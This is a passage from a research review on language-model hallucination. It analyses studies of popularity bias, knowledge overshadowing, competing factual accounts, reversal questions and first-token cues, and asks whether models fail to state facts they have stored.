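Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the competition as a weighing of learned associations. Simplified to one right and one wrong answer, their account amounts to

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid q)}{P(\text{right} \mid q)} = \frac{f_{\text{wrong}}}{f_{\text{right}}} \times \frac{e_{\text{wrong}}}{e_{\text{right}}}$$

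where *f* is how often the training text contained each association and *e* is how well each answer fits the details of the question *q*. Suppose the wrong association is five times as frequent. If the details favour the right answer by three to one, the wrong answer still wins by five to three. If they favour it by ten to one, the right answer wins by two to one.

The paper's central theorem assumes that the details do not change the odds at all, which sets the second ratio to 1. It follows almost immediately that the more frequent association wins. Hu and colleagues relax this assumption in a more general version. If the details can change the odds only by a limited factor, the more frequent association still wins when its advantage in frequency is large enough. They also expect less competition between two answers that are often discussed together in training text, since the model can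 then learn which answer fits which context.

The formula also shows why the two views are hard to separate. A model that has learned a fact only weakly will make little use of the details that point to it, so the second ratio will do little to offset a wrong answer's higher frequency. Rarity and crowding out may therefore contribute to the same error.

A popular wrong answer suggests a bias towards popular answers, but it is evidence of hidden knowledge only if the model has also stored the right answer. A model that never learned who directed a film has to guess or decline to answer, and a well-known director is a reasonable guess.

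### Wrong answers about films, songs and basketball players

Ni and colleagues asked six models for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players, then compared the wrong answers with the right ones. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B and four Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Popularity is again the number of Wikipedia language versions, and co-occurrence is the number of shared Wikipedia documents.

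According to their summary, roughly 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, and 20% to 40% co-occurred more often with the subject. The results for the five other models, all open-weight, are below.

| Question | Wrong answer is more popular | Wrong answer co-occurs more often |
|---|---|---|
| Film director | 48–64% | 5–10% |
| Song performer | 44–60% | 9–16% |
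| Player's birthplace | 69–79% | 33–47% |

The baseline for the first column is probably somewhat above half. A wrong director picked at random from the right answers to other questions would be more popular than the right one about half the time, but the questions that models get wrong tend to have less popular right answers. The figures for films and songs are close to this baseline and show little or no preference for popular names, while the figures for birthplaces are well above it.

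The second column has a much lower baseline, because a randomly chosen director would rarely appear alongside a film more often than its own director does. Even 5% to 16% therefore suggests that some errors come from a name's association with the subject. But at least five in six wrong answers about films and songs did not appear with the subject more often than the right answer did. In eight of the ten combinations of an open-weight model with films or songs, the median wrong answer never appeared in a Wikipedia document with the subject, though a count of zero can also mean that the researchers could not find the entity.

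The medians for GPT-3.5's wrong answers show how much the pattern varies between relations:

| Question | Popularity (right answer / answer given) | Co-occurrence (right answer / answer given) |
|---|---|---|
| Film director | 21 / 5 | 5 / 2 |
| Song performer | 31.5 / 39 | 7 / 4.5 |
| Player's birthplace | 75 / 186 | 1 / 1 |

When GPT-3.5 named the wrong director for a film, that director was typically much less popular than the right one, the opposite of what we would expect if famous names crowded out known facts. These errors were few, since it named the right director for 94% of the films. When it got birthplaces wrong, it gave well-known cities and repeated them. Only 13% of its wrong birthplaces were distinct, compared with 79% of its wrong directors and 82% of its wrong performers.

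Ni and colleagues did not check whether the models had stored the right answers, and some of their results suggest that they often had not. The preference for popular answers was strongest for birthplaces, where the models were least accurate. GPT-3.5 answered 35% of those questions correctly, and the open-weight models between 4% and 13%. A model that does not know where a player was born can improve its odds by naming a large city, since many players come from large cities. Ni and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may name a better-known film director because it does not know the right one. In both cases the model would be making an informed guess, with no known fact to crowd out.

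### Confidence in wrong answers

Guessing would be a less natural explanation if models were especially confident in popular wrong answers. Ni and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. They then computed partial rank correlations, which relate confidence to one kind of popularity while holding the other kinds constant.

For wrong answers about films, the correlation between confidence and co-occurrence was 0.50 in GPT-3.5 and between 0.18 and 0.27 in the open-weight models. For songs, it was 0.66 in GPT-3.5 and between 0.14 and 0.46 in the others. For birthplaces, there was almost no correlation (−0.10 to 0.04). Among the three Qwen2.5 models, which differ mainly in size, the correlation was no weaker in the larger models.

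The popularity of the answer itself correlated less consistently with confidence. For films, the correlation was between 0.19 and 0.31 in the open-weight models but −0.11 in GPT-3.5. For songs, it ranged from −0.01 to 0.21. An answer's link to the question therefore predicts misplaced confidence better than its popularity does, at least in GPT-3.5.

A model asked who directed a film might name someone else associated with it, such as the producer, with some confidence. The producer's name may have crowded out the director's, which the model also knows, or the model may have learned that the producer worked on the film without learning who directed it. The model's confidence alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

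Strongly associated answers are also more often right than wrong. When Ni and colleagues classified answers as right or wrong by co-occurrence alone, the classification was correct for 88% of film answers and 87% of song answers. Using the models' own confidence instead was correct for only 82% and 81%. Treating strongly associated answers as correct could not work this well if strongly associated wrong answers caused most of the errors.

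### Training a model on unequal facts

In ordinary training text, popular answers differ from rare ones in many ways at once, which makes the effect of popularity hard to isolate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, avoided this problem by controlling what models learned. They use "overshadowing" to mean that a more common statement suppresses a less common one that shares most of its wording.

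One training set used to study this effect contains artificial facts about where events took place. Five statements about different events have the answer "Dubai", and a sixth, about the toy maker Majorette moving its headquarters, has the answer "Istanbul". All six include the same question about the event's location. If the model answers "Dubai" when asked about Majorette, the common answer has overshadowed the rare one.

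Zhang and colleagues define relative popularity as

$$P = \frac{m}{n}$$

where *m* is the number of statements with the common answer and *n* the number with the rare answer. Here *P* is 5. They measure the damage with a relative hallucination rate:

$$R = \frac{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{question about the rare fact})}{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{question about a common fact})}$$

For example, if a model answered "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai events and 45% of the Istanbul ones, *R* would be 0.5. Dividing by the model's accuracy on the common facts corrects for how well it learned the common answer.

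To find out how *R* depends on *P*, the researchers trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, with ratios of 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 to one. The results followed a logarithmic curve:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

The constant α sets how steeply the rate rises, and $P_c$ is the ratio at which the fitted line reaches zero. Because the law is logarithmic, multiplying *P* by a given factor always adds the same amount to *R*. Increasing the Dubai statements from five to ten adds α log 2, or about 0.69α, and so does increasing them from 50 to 100. Each new statement therefore raises *R* by less than the one before. The law can hold only over a limited range, since *R* cannot keep rising once the model always gives the common answer.

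Similar equations describe how overshadowing varies with relative length and model size. Relative length is the number of tokens in the prompt divided by the number that distinguish the rare fact. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" does so, and it is one of seven tokens, so the relative length is 7. A model completed this sentence with "Kim Jong Un". Larger models showed more overshadowing.

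Zhang and colleagues then trained existing models on artificial facts in ordinary English and predicted their error rates from the lines fitted to the random sequences. On average, the predictions were off by 8% of the observed rate. This suggests that the law describes something general about how models learn from unequal data.

### Rarity in the controlled experiments

According to Zhang and colleagues, more dominant facts can crowd out even facts that are not rare. Their English training sets do not test this claim, because the rare fact appears in only one statement per set, although the model went through the data 40 times. The paper's totals show this. Each task has ten sets at each of six ratios of common to rare statements. With one rare statement per set, there would be 10 × (2 + 5 + 10 + 25 + 50 + 100) = 1,920 common statements and 60 rare ones, which add up to the 1,980 that the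 paper reports for each task.

A model trained on 1,000 statements of a fact and 5,000 of its rival might do much better than a model trained on one statement of the fact and five of its rival. The law implies that they would do equally badly, because *P* is 5 in both cases. To test this, researchers would have to vary *n* while keeping *P* constant.

The design keeps the number of rare statements at one, so a fact's own rarity cannot explain why errors increase from one ratio to the next. Something about the number of rivals must matter. This is better evidence of competition than the correlations from films and songs.

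This result still does not establish that the models had stored the rare fact. The training data contained it, but Zhang and colleagues report no separate test of whether the models retained it. A model that had not retained the Istanbul statement would also answer "Dubai" more often as that answer became more dominant.

The effect of size is also hard to reconcile with results from ordinary facts. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, Google's larger Gemma models recalled a greater share of the facts they encoded than the smaller ones did. Competition from popular wrong answers may still affect larger models more, all else being equal, but evidently not enough to cancel the other benefits of size.

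### What a decoding correction recovers

A correction that Zhang and colleagues apply when the model generates its answer provides indirect evidence of storage. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it cannot teach the model anything. The method hides one token of the question at a time and measures how the probabilities of possible answers change. If hiding a token makes little difference, the model has probably been neglecting it. The method then scores each candidate answer *y* by

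$$\log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

where *X* is the full question and *X'* is the question with the neglected token hidden.

When asked to name a famous African researcher in machine learning, one model answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bengio has a probability of 0.50 given the full question and 0.60 when "African" is hidden. His score is log(0.50/0.60), or −0.18. An African researcher whose probability drops from 0.05 to 0.005 when the word is hidden scores log(0.05/0.005), or 2.30, and becomes the answer. Only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability are eligible, which prevents the method from choosing absurd answers.

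On artificial facts about the timing of events, the correction raised Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0% and Mistral-7B's from 39.5% to 61.2%. On random token sequences, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 46.8% for Llama and from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral. The correction removed roughly a third to two-fifths of the errors in each case. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the gains on token sequences, because an answer could be any token in a large vocabulary. The models must have retained information about many of the facts they failed to state.

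However, these gains do not demonstrate hidden knowledge in the strict sense, because the correction computes an external score, using only output probabilities. They show that greedy decoding can miss facts the model has learned, but a suitable comparison of outputs recovers those facts without access to hidden states. Overshadowing could therefore widen the probe–generation gap while adding little to the knowledge that only a probe can find.

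The paper's other successes came on two datasets that put the right answer in the prompt, so neither tests whether a model can state a stored fact. On MemoTrap, a model must end a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar word that the prompt specifies. On NQ-Swap, it must take an answer from a passage in which the researchers have replaced the original name. The correction raised accuracy by up to 13.1 points on MemoTrap and 18.3 points on NQ-Swap.

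The correction helped much less with ordinary factual questions. It raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 22.1% to 24.3% on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and from 56.0% to 56.3% on TriviaQA. That removed about 3% of the errors on the first and under 1% on the second. If overshadowing caused a large share of everyday factual errors, and the correction worked as well on them as on artificial facts, the improvement should be much larger. Either overshadowing errors are less common in ordinary questions than in artificial tests, or they take forms that hiding one token does not correct.

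### Facts with two documented accounts

Real sources often give competing answers to the same factual question. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, used about 400 such disagreements to build ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 closed-book questions. They searched web pages that a standard quality filter would discard and found pairs of documents that gave incompatible accounts of the same fact. A second model then looked for independent support for each account, and human reviewers checked the results.

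One question concerns Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The model is instructed to state every value it recalls if reputable sources differ. An answer counts as complete if it includes all the documented values, partial if it includes only some of them, and failed if it includes none or endorses another value. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the answers and agreed with human graders about 92% of the time.

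Kimi K3, the best of the 32 models, answered 52.4% of the questions completely and 45.3% partially, and failed on 2.4%. Models therefore usually knew something about the fact but often gave only one of the two accounts. Small models more often knew neither.

Pan and colleagues call these long-tail facts, although many of the subjects are famous. The questions cover Marilyn Monroe's death and Frederick Douglass's birth as well as vote counts and product prices. The particular account is rare, which fits the earlier evidence that how often a subject and answer appear together matters more than the subject's fame.

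To test whether the more common account crowds out the other, the researchers counted the documents in a web corpus that supported each account, excluding those used to build the question. They then estimated the effect of each count while holding the other constant. The table shows the change in percentage points for a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of each count.

| More documents for | Complete | Partial | Failed |
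|---|---|---|---|
| The more common account | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| The less common account | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

This is close to a direct test of the two views. More text about the common account reduces the rate of complete answers by four points, as the crowding-out view predicts. The rate rises with more text about the less common account, as the rarity view predicts, and this effect is nearly four times as large.

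However, the first row understates the competition, because extra text about the common account also turns failures into partial answers. The comparison is fairer when limited to answers that contain at least one account and no error. On average across the 32 models, about 33% of those answers were complete. By the estimates above, that share would fall to about 24% with more text about the common account and rise to about 53% with more text about the less common one. An account's own frequency still matters roughly twice as much as the competing account's. These are associations in a single corpus that may differ from the models' training data, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

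Some pairs of answers hardly compete. Asked for the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic, 30 of the 32 models gave both 50 million and 100 million. Asked when Grameen Bank was founded, 27 gave either 1974 or 1976, and none gave both. Writers often present the two death tolls as a range, whereas a text about the bank will usually give one year. This fits Hu and colleagues' expectation that answers compete less when they are discussed together in training text.

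Pan and colleagues did not systematically test whether the models had stored the accounts they omitted, but two of their examples show that a model can omit an account it has stored. Without thinking, the small model Qwen3.5-2B gave 1818 as Douglass's year of birth and added that some sources suggest 1817. With thinking, it gave only 1818 and called it the generally accepted year. The larger Qwen3.5-4B first gave both 4 and 5 August for Monroe's death, but after thinking it answered that no reputable source reports a different date.

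In large models, thinking had the opposite effect more often. It raised the share of complete answers by 14 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Sol and by 13 in GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Unless the models inferred the second account, they must have known both accounts for many questions where they would have given only one without thinking.

A model can omit an account even when no other account has crowded it out. For example, it may recall both dates for Mother Teresa, decide that the second is her baptism, and leave it out despite the instructions. That omission would reflect a judgment about the sources.

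### Fame and the choice between two scientists

If popular answers crowd out known ones, models should often choose a famous but wrong candidate over the right one. Hu and colleagues tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question describes a person in terms that fit both candidates, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, one question describes a physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The candidates are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the last clause rules out Einstein.

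The researchers measured each scientist's fame by combining the page views, length and number of external links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions. If a model tended to choose famous names, that percentage would be higher among the questions it answered wrongly. Across four models, each tested with two levels of thinking, it was between 44.6% and 57.1%.

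All eight settings produced fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one:

| Model and setting | Errors when the wrong candidate is more famous | Errors otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |

Questions were also easier when the candidates included a very famous scientist. When at least one candidate was in the top 1% by fame, GPT-5.2's error rate with high thinking fell from 10.9% to 5.1%.

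These results are evidence against a simple preference for famous names, but they do not show that fame has no effect. A model knows a great deal about a famous wrong candidate, including the fact that rules that person out. For example, any model that has learned much about physics will know that Einstein won the Nobel Prize. Fame could therefore make a candidate more tempting but also easier to exclude, with the second effect outweighing the first. In support of this, Hu and colleagues found more errors when a model did not know the fact excluding the wrong candidate than when it did not know the corresponding fact about the right one. A cleaner test would compare famous and obscure candidates only on questions where the model knew both facts.

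The format also limits the conclusion, because the model chooses between two names supplied in the question and does not have to recall an obscure one. Fame may have more influence when a model must produce a name unaided, as in the questions about films and birthplaces.

Of the four studies, only this one systematically checked what the models knew. Hu and colleagues asked about each candidate separately, for example whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low thinking answered both questions correctly for 2,233 of the 2,925 pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 424 of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors, and the share ranged from 36% to 80% across all settings.

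Probably few of the correct replies were lucky guesses. In each pair of questions, the right answer to one is "yes" and to the other "no", so a model that guessed would get both wrong about as often as it got both right. Claude got both wrong in only 25 pairs.

Claude's error rate was nevertheless much lower when it had answered both separate questions correctly (19%) than when it had not (40%). The remaining errors also differ from the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues measured, because the model could state each fact when asked directly and failed only when it had to use both facts to choose a person. This is good evidence that models can follow the wrong association even when they know the relevant facts, but not that they are unable to state a known fact when asked a simple question.

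Hu and colleagues conclude that specific associations, such as a link between a scientist and an award or an institution, mislead models, and not fame in general. The results on films and songs support this, since GPT-3.5's confidence in its wrong answers depended on their links to the question and hardly at all on their general popularity. But Hu and colleagues could not count associations in the training data of the models they tested, so they infer a strong association from the error that it is supposed to explain. With an open model whose training text is searchable, researchers could check this independently by counting how often each candidate appears with the award or institution in question, and testing whether those counts predict which known facts the model fails to use.

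## The view that the form of the question matters more than the fact

In the tests with pairs of scientists, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes failed to use facts that it could state when asked directly. A third view holds that this is typical, and that whether a model states a fact it has stored often depends on the form of the question. A model may state the fact when the question runs in one direction but not the other. It may be unable to produce the answer on its own, but able to pick it from a list or complete it when given the first few letters. If this view is right, some of the facts that a model seems unable to state are ones that researchers asked about in an awkward way.

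### Direct and reverse questions

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2024), the best-known evidence for this view, reported that models trained on "A is B" often fail to answer "What is B?" For example, a model may be able to state that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but not name the band that played its first gig there. Later researchers attributed this failure to the training objective, which trains models to predict text only forwards, or to training data that state a relation more often in one order than the other.

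Calderon and colleagues found the same asymmetry in recent models. GPT-5 passes both wordings of the direct question for 82.9% of the facts it encodes, and both wordings of the reverse question for 74%. All of the 13 models except Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse on reverse questions. Restricting the comparison to encoded facts could favour direct questions, because the encoding tasks ask for the same entity that direct questions do. But the difference remained when the researchers included all facts, and when they compared the two directions within each type of answer.

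The disadvantage may be larger than nine points, because some reverse questions contain an extra clue. One direct question is about the event where the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered. Many films could have premiered at that event, the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the reverse question also gives the director, Paola Cortellesi. A model that knows her films could answer it without knowing anything about the festival.

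The finding that rewording a question makes no significant difference is weaker evidence than it sounds. The tests compared overall pass rates, so they would not detect a rewording that made a model miss some facts but state as many others. The researchers also corrected strictly for the number of tests, so a single result needed a p-value below about 0.0001 to count on its own, and differences of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

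### What multiple choice adds

Calderon and colleagues also put each question in multiple-choice form, with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones. In this form, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers conclude that models have learned the link in both directions but fail to produce the answer in one.

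Multiple choice tests recognition, but a model can also pass by elimination. One question asks for the bassist who formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again, and the options are Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. Grant and Kerr were two of those three former members, so a model that knows the earlier band's line-up can rule them out. The reverse question asks for the band's name, and the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question already mentions Friends Again as the earlier band, so even a model that knows nothing about these bands can narrow the options to three. Some reverse questions include extra clues that make elimination even easier.

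Random guessing is less of a problem. A model that picked one of the four options at random each time would need at least five correct picks in eight to pass, and the probability of that is

$$\sum_{j=5}^{8}\binom{8}{j}\,0.25^{j}\,0.75^{8-j} \approx 0.027$$

A consistent hunch is more likely to succeed. A model that always picks the same name, wherever it appears in the list, has a one in four chance of passing, or one in two after ruling out two options. If that name is correct, the model would probably pass both wordings of the question.

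An easy test can also shrink differences, since scores can't differ much if models answer nearly everything correctly. That could make the reverse disadvantage disappear but could not turn it into an advantage, whereas elimination could. The result therefore shows that models have some usable information about the reverse direction, though not necessarily the whole link. Questions about events after a model's training would show how well it can score by elimination alone.

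Multiple choice, like P(True), is an external score because it relies on the model's output. Knowledge counts as hidden only if no external score reveals it. A reverse fact that a model recognises in multiple choice but can't produce therefore adds to the probe–generation gap but isn't necessarily hidden knowledge.

### Supplying the first token

Giving a model the beginning of the answer is a smaller hint than giving it a list of options. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open-weight models, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on about 12,000 closed-book English questions. They started each model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue by greedy decoding. Their main results exclude single-token answers, because the first token would be the whole answer.

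The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and at least 40% in all but the three weakest models. It also made some correct answers wrong.

| Model | Errors without the cue | Errors the cue corrects | Right answers it spoils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 10,875 | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5,936 | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,628 | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,058 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
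| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4,006 | 44.5% | 4.8% |

Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them. The improvement depended on the right token. A random token lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, and in two Llama models a plausible but wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. A neutral opening ("Given the question, my answer is:") made almost no difference.

Some errors had little to do with recall. In the largest model of each family, between 15% and 19% of errors remained even when the researchers supplied the entire answer. A model sometimes continues past the end of the answer, as when Llama-3.1-8B turned "Colorado" into "Colorado River".

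### How much the cue gives away

The first token may also give the model new information. A model that has not stored which city hosted the 1900 Olympics can guess Paris if it is told that the name starts with "P". To find out how much this matters, Sok and colleagues checked whether the correct start was already among the model's probable first tokens. They took the most probable first tokens that together covered 95% of the probability and completed each one. The last column below shows how many errors a perfect judge could correct by choosing among these completions.

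| Model | Correct start among the candidates? | Share of errors | Cue corrects | Perfect choice corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 43% | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 57% | 40.4% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | 41% | 49.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 59% | 44.6% | 22.6% |

When the correct start is among the candidates, the cue mostly settles a choice the model had already narrowed down. When the correct start is missing, a perfect choice among the candidates still corrects about a quarter of the errors, presumably by reaching the answer under another name or wording, but the cue corrects considerably more. These cases account for half of all the corrections in the 8B model and 56% in the 70B model, and they are also where the cue provides the most new information.

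The cue helped more when it fit several answers than when it fit only one. Among all questions for which the model had not considered the correct start, including those it answered correctly without a cue, accuracy with the cue exceeded that of a perfect choice by about 8 points when the first token belonged to a single answer in the dataset, and by 10 to 16 points when 2 to 20 answers shared it. To complete the right answer from an ambiguous start, a model also has to use the question. But it could be using the question to make a better guess, so this doesn't establish that it had stored the fact.

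Sok and colleagues also compared the cue with reasoning. They let two Llama models reason through each question 16 times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Reasoning solved 77% of the errors that the cue corrected in the 8B model and 62% in the 70B model, compared with 59% and 47% of all errors. Calderon and colleagues turned thinking off when they measured whether a fact was encoded, and they required more right answers than wrong ones. One right answer in 16 attempts is much weaker evidence, though Sok and colleagues incorrectly describe it as the same criterion. The overlap between reasoning and the cue could also arise because some questions are easier than others by any method.

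A better control compares a correct start to the answer with a wrong one to which the model had given about the same probability. The researchers paired questions from the same dataset with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's answer. Every token was correct for one question and wrong for the other, which cancels out any effect of the token itself. They used only questions for which the model had not considered the correct start. The main comparison covers questions where the model's probabilities for the two starts differed by at most a factor of about 2.7.

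Both cues usually changed the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correct cue did so for 74% of questions and the wrong one for 78%, so a change of answer says nothing about knowledge. But the four models that the researchers tested continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of questions, where chance would give 50%. If a model recognises the correct start in a fraction *r* of questions and is equally likely to favour either start in the rest, then

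$$r + \frac{1-r}{2} = 0.60 \text{ to } 0.67$$

which puts *r* between about 20% and 33%. That is a real effect, but for most of these questions there is no sign of recognition.

Even this figure may include some inference, since a model could prefer a French-looking surname for a question about a French novelist without knowing which novelist is meant. Matching answers by more specific type lowered the preference in Llama-3.1-8B only slightly, from 72.2% to 68.8% of pairs, but those types do not capture nationality or period.

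Models also recognise the right start to an answer more easily than they find it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers tried all 26 letters and 10 digits as the first character of each answer. By exact matching, at least one completion was right for 64% of questions, but the most probable completion was right for only 52%, compared with 50% for greedy decoding. When the model's own first character was wrong, it continued from the right character more confidently than from the median alternative in 83% of cases, but more confidently than from its own choice in only 40%. An external score thus contains information about the right answer but often ranks the model's own wrong answer higher.

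### Answer length, script and answer type

Sok and colleagues found that supplying the first token of an answer raised accuracy less when the answer was longer, since one token reveals less of a long answer. Across the models, the gain ranged from 12 to 70 points for one-token answers and from 2 to 12 points for answers of five or more tokens. Even so, supplying more tokens usually added less than the first had. In 13 of the 16 models, one was the most common number of tokens needed to correct an error, whatever the minimum length of the answers.

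How much a token reveals depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Qwen-2.5-72B's score by exact matching rose by 8 points when the token it received was a single character, and by 17 when the token had four or more characters. The same model can therefore appear to make more or fewer recoverable errors on the same kind of question, depending on where the tokenizer cuts a name. This is the clearest evidence that part of the improvement comes from the information in the cue.

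Script makes a similar difference. On MKQA, a set of questions translated into many languages, the cue raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 20 points in English but only 9 in Russian. The first token of a Russian answer is often a single letter, which narrows the possibilities very little. Chinese and Korean answers also tend to begin with a single character, but that character specifies much more of a name.

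There is much less evidence about whether dates, numbers, names and places differ. Sok and colleagues give one breakdown, for Llama-3.1-8B in the test with paired cues. The share of pairs in which the model favoured the correct starts ranged from 64% for dates to 81% for titles of works. If the 873 pairs had the same mix of types as the full set of questions, each figure would come from only about 60 pairs. The gap would then be about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence of a real difference because dates and titles are the lowest and highest of seven types. A difference would be plausible, since the first word of a title rules out more alternatives than the first digits of a year do.

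Grading can also create apparent differences between types. In a check of 200 responses in four languages, the automatic grader wrongly rejected 13, and five of those gave only the year where the listed answer was a full date. *Inside-Out* does not cover this variation, because the answers for all four of its relations are names of people or organisations.

### Right answers that begin in several ways

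Wording can also affect an answer's chances when a fact has several correct names. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, added up the probabilities of every first token with which an accepted form of the answer could begin:

$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{v \in S} P(v \mid q)$$

Here *S* is the set of those tokens. In one of their examples, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "St" 0.115 and "C" 0.131, and all the accepted starts together had about 0.5. Greedy decoding still chose a wrong answer, because the most probable single token was "Mos", the beginning of "Moscow", at 0.312.

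The researchers call an error a commitment failure if the model assigned a total probability of at least 0.2 to the possible starts of a correct answer. In nine instruction-tuned models, these failures made up 16% to 47% of errors, and the share rose with model size in both the Qwen and Llama families. They conclude that larger models more often give wrong answers about facts they know.

About 80% of these failures do not show this, however, because the model's reply began with an accepted first token and went wrong later. A model that answers "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith" has given "Adam" a high probability, but that is no evidence that it represented the correct answer internally. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish such cases from those in which the model did represent it.

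Grading probably inflates this group as well. Yeom and colleagues counted a reply as wrong unless it contained one of the listed answers word for word. By this standard, Llama-3.1-70B answered 44.7% of questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open correctly. Sok and colleagues, who used a language model as the grader, report 90.9% and 54.0% for the same model on the two datasets, so the mix of questions can't explain the lower score. Prompts or compressed weights may explain some of the difference, but in Sok and colleagues' data, exact matching alone lowers this model's average accuracy over three datasets from 66% to 49%. A right answer in an unlisted wording will usually begin with a correct token, so Yeom and colleagues would count it as a commitment failure. Larger models give more right answers, so strict grading could also produce part of the rise with size.

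The remaining failures, in which the reply began with a wrong token, are better evidence. They made up 3% to 10% of all errors. In Qwen3.5-9B, the most probable correct token in these cases had an average probability of 0.26, compared with 0.78 for right answers that passed the same 0.2 threshold. Part of this difference follows from how these failures are defined, since a correct token with a probability above 0.5 would have ranked first.

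Splitting probability across alternative names is mainly a problem for smaller models and for base models, which have had no instruction tuning. In Llama-3.1-70B after tuning, one token held 99% of the correct answer's probability in these failures, compared with 76% in the 1B model. Large tuned models therefore fail because a wrong token is more probable than the right one, and adding up the probabilities of alternative names would correct few of their answers.

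### Why thinking helps with simple questions

Thinking narrowed the recall gap between direct and reverse questions in nine of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. It recovered about the same proportion of failures in each direction, roughly 70%.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as *Inside-Out*, examines why thinking helps at all with questions that need no intermediate steps. It tests three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. It samples 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions, half from EntityQuestions and half from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. It then measures pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled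 answers is right.

Reasoning raised pass@*k* for every model and dataset, often by more at large *k*, so models could reach some answers they had almost never given without it. Questions labelled as requiring reasoning or several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, although there were too few for a precise comparison. This suggests that reasoning helps by improving recall rather than by breaking the question into parts.

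Some of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think.", repeated until the text was as long as the original. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Many copies of the phrase worked better than one, but on SimpleQA-Verified the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

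The content of the reasoning matters too. With reasoning off, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings and answered correctly. The researchers then removed any statement that gave the answer away and supplied the other facts as context with reasoning off, and the model answered correctly again. When given meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both datasets, supplying such facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@*k*.

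Gekhman and colleagues credit these related facts with most of the benefit of reasoning. Their results for single answers are less clear. Elsewhere they report accuracies of 27.9% and 56.9% with ordinary reasoning. If those figures are comparable with the ones above, repeating a meaningless phrase produced about three-quarters of the gain from ordinary reasoning on one dataset and seven-eighths on the other. Related facts may matter mainly for answers that a model reaches only occasionally.

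Unlike the first token of the correct answer, these facts come from the model itself, so they are better evidence that the model had stored something the bare question failed to bring out. False ones can also mislead the model. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right in 71% of cases when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, and in 32% when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question.

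The kind of reasoning matters as well. When Calderon and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the models more often gave at least one right answer in eight attempts but less often gave the right answer consistently. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that even models trained to reason do not, by default, reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that further reinforcement learning can help. Which facts a model fails to state therefore depends partly on how it was trained to reason.

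### Which facts change with the form of the question

If form affected only the size of the gap, a harder format would lose additional facts but recover none. The totals that Calderon and colleagues report for GPT-5 allow a rough check. The model passes all four questions for 64.6% of the facts it encodes. Combined with its pass rates for each direction, this gives the following percentages of encoded facts:

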